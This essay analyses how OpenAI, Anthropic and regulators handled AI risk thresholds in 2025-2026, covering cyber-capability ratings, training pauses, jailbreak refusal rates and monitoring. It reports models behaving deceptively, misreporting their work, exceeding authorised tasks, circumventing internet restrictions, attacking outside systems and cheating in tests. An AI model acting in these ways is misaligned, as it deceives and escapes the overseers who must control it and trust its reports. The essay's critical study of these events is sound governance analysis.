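In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology, and described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It first treated a model as High in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other software. It took this precaution without definite proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI started on the defence before it was certain it needed one, which is roughly how a tripwire should work.

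In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to be labelled High in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that month that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Either reading is possible, because the framework lists the safeguard without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk beside it. An if-then commitment is of little use when people can't agree on its conditions.

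GPT-6 Astra was a much harder test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also lists this finding as one reason for that summer's training pauses.

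According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 1 September that its Astra model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

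In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI only partly kept to its framework in August, when it delayed its largest training run but continued smaller-scale training. It could reply that the framework required a halt only until it had specified the safeguards, which it was doing at the time. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it still used the old definition of Critical.

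OpenAI therefore worked out much of what a Critical model needed while it already had one. Outsiders had no detailed standard, published beforehand, to check the safeguards against. The threshold also wasn't the only reason for the two-week pause in training, which OpenAI links to the attack on Hugging Face by other models.

The new safeguards did cost something. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Whether they are sufficient is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

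1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other systems to catch what the model doesn't refuse. But refusals alone would fall well short of Karnofsky's standard that a determined attacker should reliably fail.

OpenAI had also set a time limit for responding to its monitors. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. When an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the highest priority, the pause came about two hours late.

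A Critical rating doesn't prevent a model's release, either. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company said it had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Defenders would have lost that help if a Critical rating had meant a ban, so restricting access may well be the better rule, although its safety depends on how well customers are vetted.

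### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. At level 3, the company had to make it hard for users to misuse the model and unlikely that criminals could steal its weights. It promised to pause releases and development as necessary if these safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons but could no longer rule it out, as was also true of OpenAI two months later. Anthropic added automated filters for conversations about weapons and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Earlier that month, however, it had made the security standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered some sophisticated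 insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and report regularly on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It had found that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also thought that a single company couldn't put in place some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protecting its weights from the most capable governments. It thought governments had been slow to act.

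The argument about competitors is serious, and Karnofsky anticipated it in 2024. He suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a developer that wasn't following such rules was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new condition is much looser, and in a close race the pledge would almost never apply. Suppose three companies with similar safeguards are within three months of each other, and one finds that its next model is too dangerous for the safeguards it has. It would have to pause under Karnofsky's clause, because nobody is ignoring the rules, but it could continue under Anthropic's condition because it has no significant lead.

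Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The new risk reports could reduce that problem if they were candid, but METR later found that the public version of the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Transformer called the rewrite the end of voluntary pauses, but Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work that summer. They did so largely after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas the old pledge was meant to make a company stop before any harm occurred.

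### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

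These faults may have come with an improvement. Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying to finish its task will sometimes find a way that its user wouldn't have allowed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work.

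OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, while rivals were releasing new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. This is the best evidence so far that an internal standard can stop a release.

OpenAI's decision to wait would be stronger evidence that thresholds are kept if the model had been an excellent product. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait as well. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short of the threshold, or whether OpenAI would have set the same threshold before a summer of embarrassing incidents.

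### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore run a business that loses money if they decide it has.

Test results will often leave companies room to choose. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can do half of the tasks of a certain kind, and tests each model on 40 of them. A model exactly at the threshold has a 44% chance of completing fewer than 20 and appearing safe. If the company acts whenever a model completes 14 or more, the chance of missing this model falls to 2%. But a model that can do only a quarter of such tasks would then have a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm.

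Treating a model as dangerous when the company "cannot rule out" danger works like the lower cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, to their credit, since it meant accepting extra burdens without proof of danger. It is harder to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The critique also points out that the High threshold for cyberattacks mentions automating hackers' work, but a model could help human hackers enormously before it could do that.

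OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improving AI could be reached late because of how it is defined. Under one of its two definitions, AI must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would amount to 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone had to halt. The other definition, a superhuman AI research scientist, is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to recognise such a system.

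Outside testers can reach very different conclusions from the developer. OpenAI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks where it could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of tests. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with some cyber safeguards switched off. That version attacked software suppliers outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported.

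Taken alone, OpenAI's results suggest that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within bounds, while the institute's suggest it was worse. Both could be right, because the tests were different and the versions of the model may have been too. The institute's findings came out 25 days after the release began.

A perfect test score has limited value, because a model that never misbehaves in 100 independent tests could still have a true misbehaviour rate of almost 3%. For the roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages during the Hugging Face incident, 3% would be about 36 agents.

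### What if a rival doesn't stop?

OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model once a rival had done so, and noted that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

That contrast makes the change look larger than it was. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it thought the safeguards worked. To lower its safeguards under the rival clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival.

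If every developer adopted this clause and kept to it, none could be the first to cut its safeguards, so the danger comes from a developer that doesn't. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI scores eight, and a careless company releases a similar model that scores three. OpenAI could then drop to four and still be more protective than that company. It would have to argue that the extra risk was small because the damage was already done, which is sometimes true but would be convenient for OpenAI even when it was false.

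### When is it right to move a threshold?

Nobody should expect the first thresholds to be right, but a company that waited for perfect ones would have none when it needed them. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards people were then working on could look ill-conceived within a year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that releasing early versions and improving them might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

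Some thresholds don't work because the test they rely on is flawed. If a company in 2024 had promised to act when a model scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems in the test might have kept even a perfect programmer below 90%, and the company would have been right to choose another test.

OpenAI's changes since July are another example. The framework had concentrated on what a model could do to the public after release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. By November, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review both before a model moved from research to internal use and before release.

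Revisions that remove a risk are harder to defend. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The highest persuasion threshold in the old version had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI thought the problem needed a response from society and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing, because the need for a wider response doesn't excuse the company from measuring its own models.

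The timing of a change to a threshold is a clue to whether the change is justified. A company that relaxes a threshold two years before any model gets near it has little to gain immediately. If it does so in the month a model reaches the threshold, it may have learned something from that model, but it also has a commercial reason to make the change. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more unless the company publishes the evidence that changed its mind.

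*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments in 2020. Its author imagines that they would have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned, and argues that AI has now done, or nearly done, everything on this imagined list. This is a good way to notice how far standards have shifted. But nobody made those promises, and in hindsight it is easy to choose thresholds that AI has already crossed. People in 2020 might also have listed several things that haven't happened.

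### What do public rules add?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act came into force in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise made in the framework can now be illegal. Developers must explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of these companies.

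The law still lets a developer choose its own thresholds. The developer can later weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

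This duty requires an estimate that most proposals for waiting leave out: when the company will reach the next tier. Suppose a company expects to reach it in 12 months, but its safeguards will take 18 months to build. The EU's AI Office, which receives the framework, can see that the safeguards will be six months late and ask what the company intends to do. The estimate may be wrong, and the company has reasons to make it reassuring, but the AI Office can compare it with what happens and with other companies' estimates.

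| | Company's own framework | California's law | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The company | The company | The company, within the code's rules |
| Must it forecast when it will reach the next one? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens if it changes the framework? | Whatever it has promised | It must publish the change and its reasons | It must send the new version to the AI Office |
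| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

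The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet California and EU requirements, shows what those rules have changed so far. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the company's own framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, part of the risk that OpenAI had dropped in 2025, but the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and hasn't set detailed tiers for it. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the company's own definition of Critical almost word for word.

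On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on how to measure AI progress and on what improvements in monitoring each new threshold should require. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had dropped its pledge because of the same problem. A shared standard would solve that problem only if the developers most likely to ignore the standard had to follow it too.
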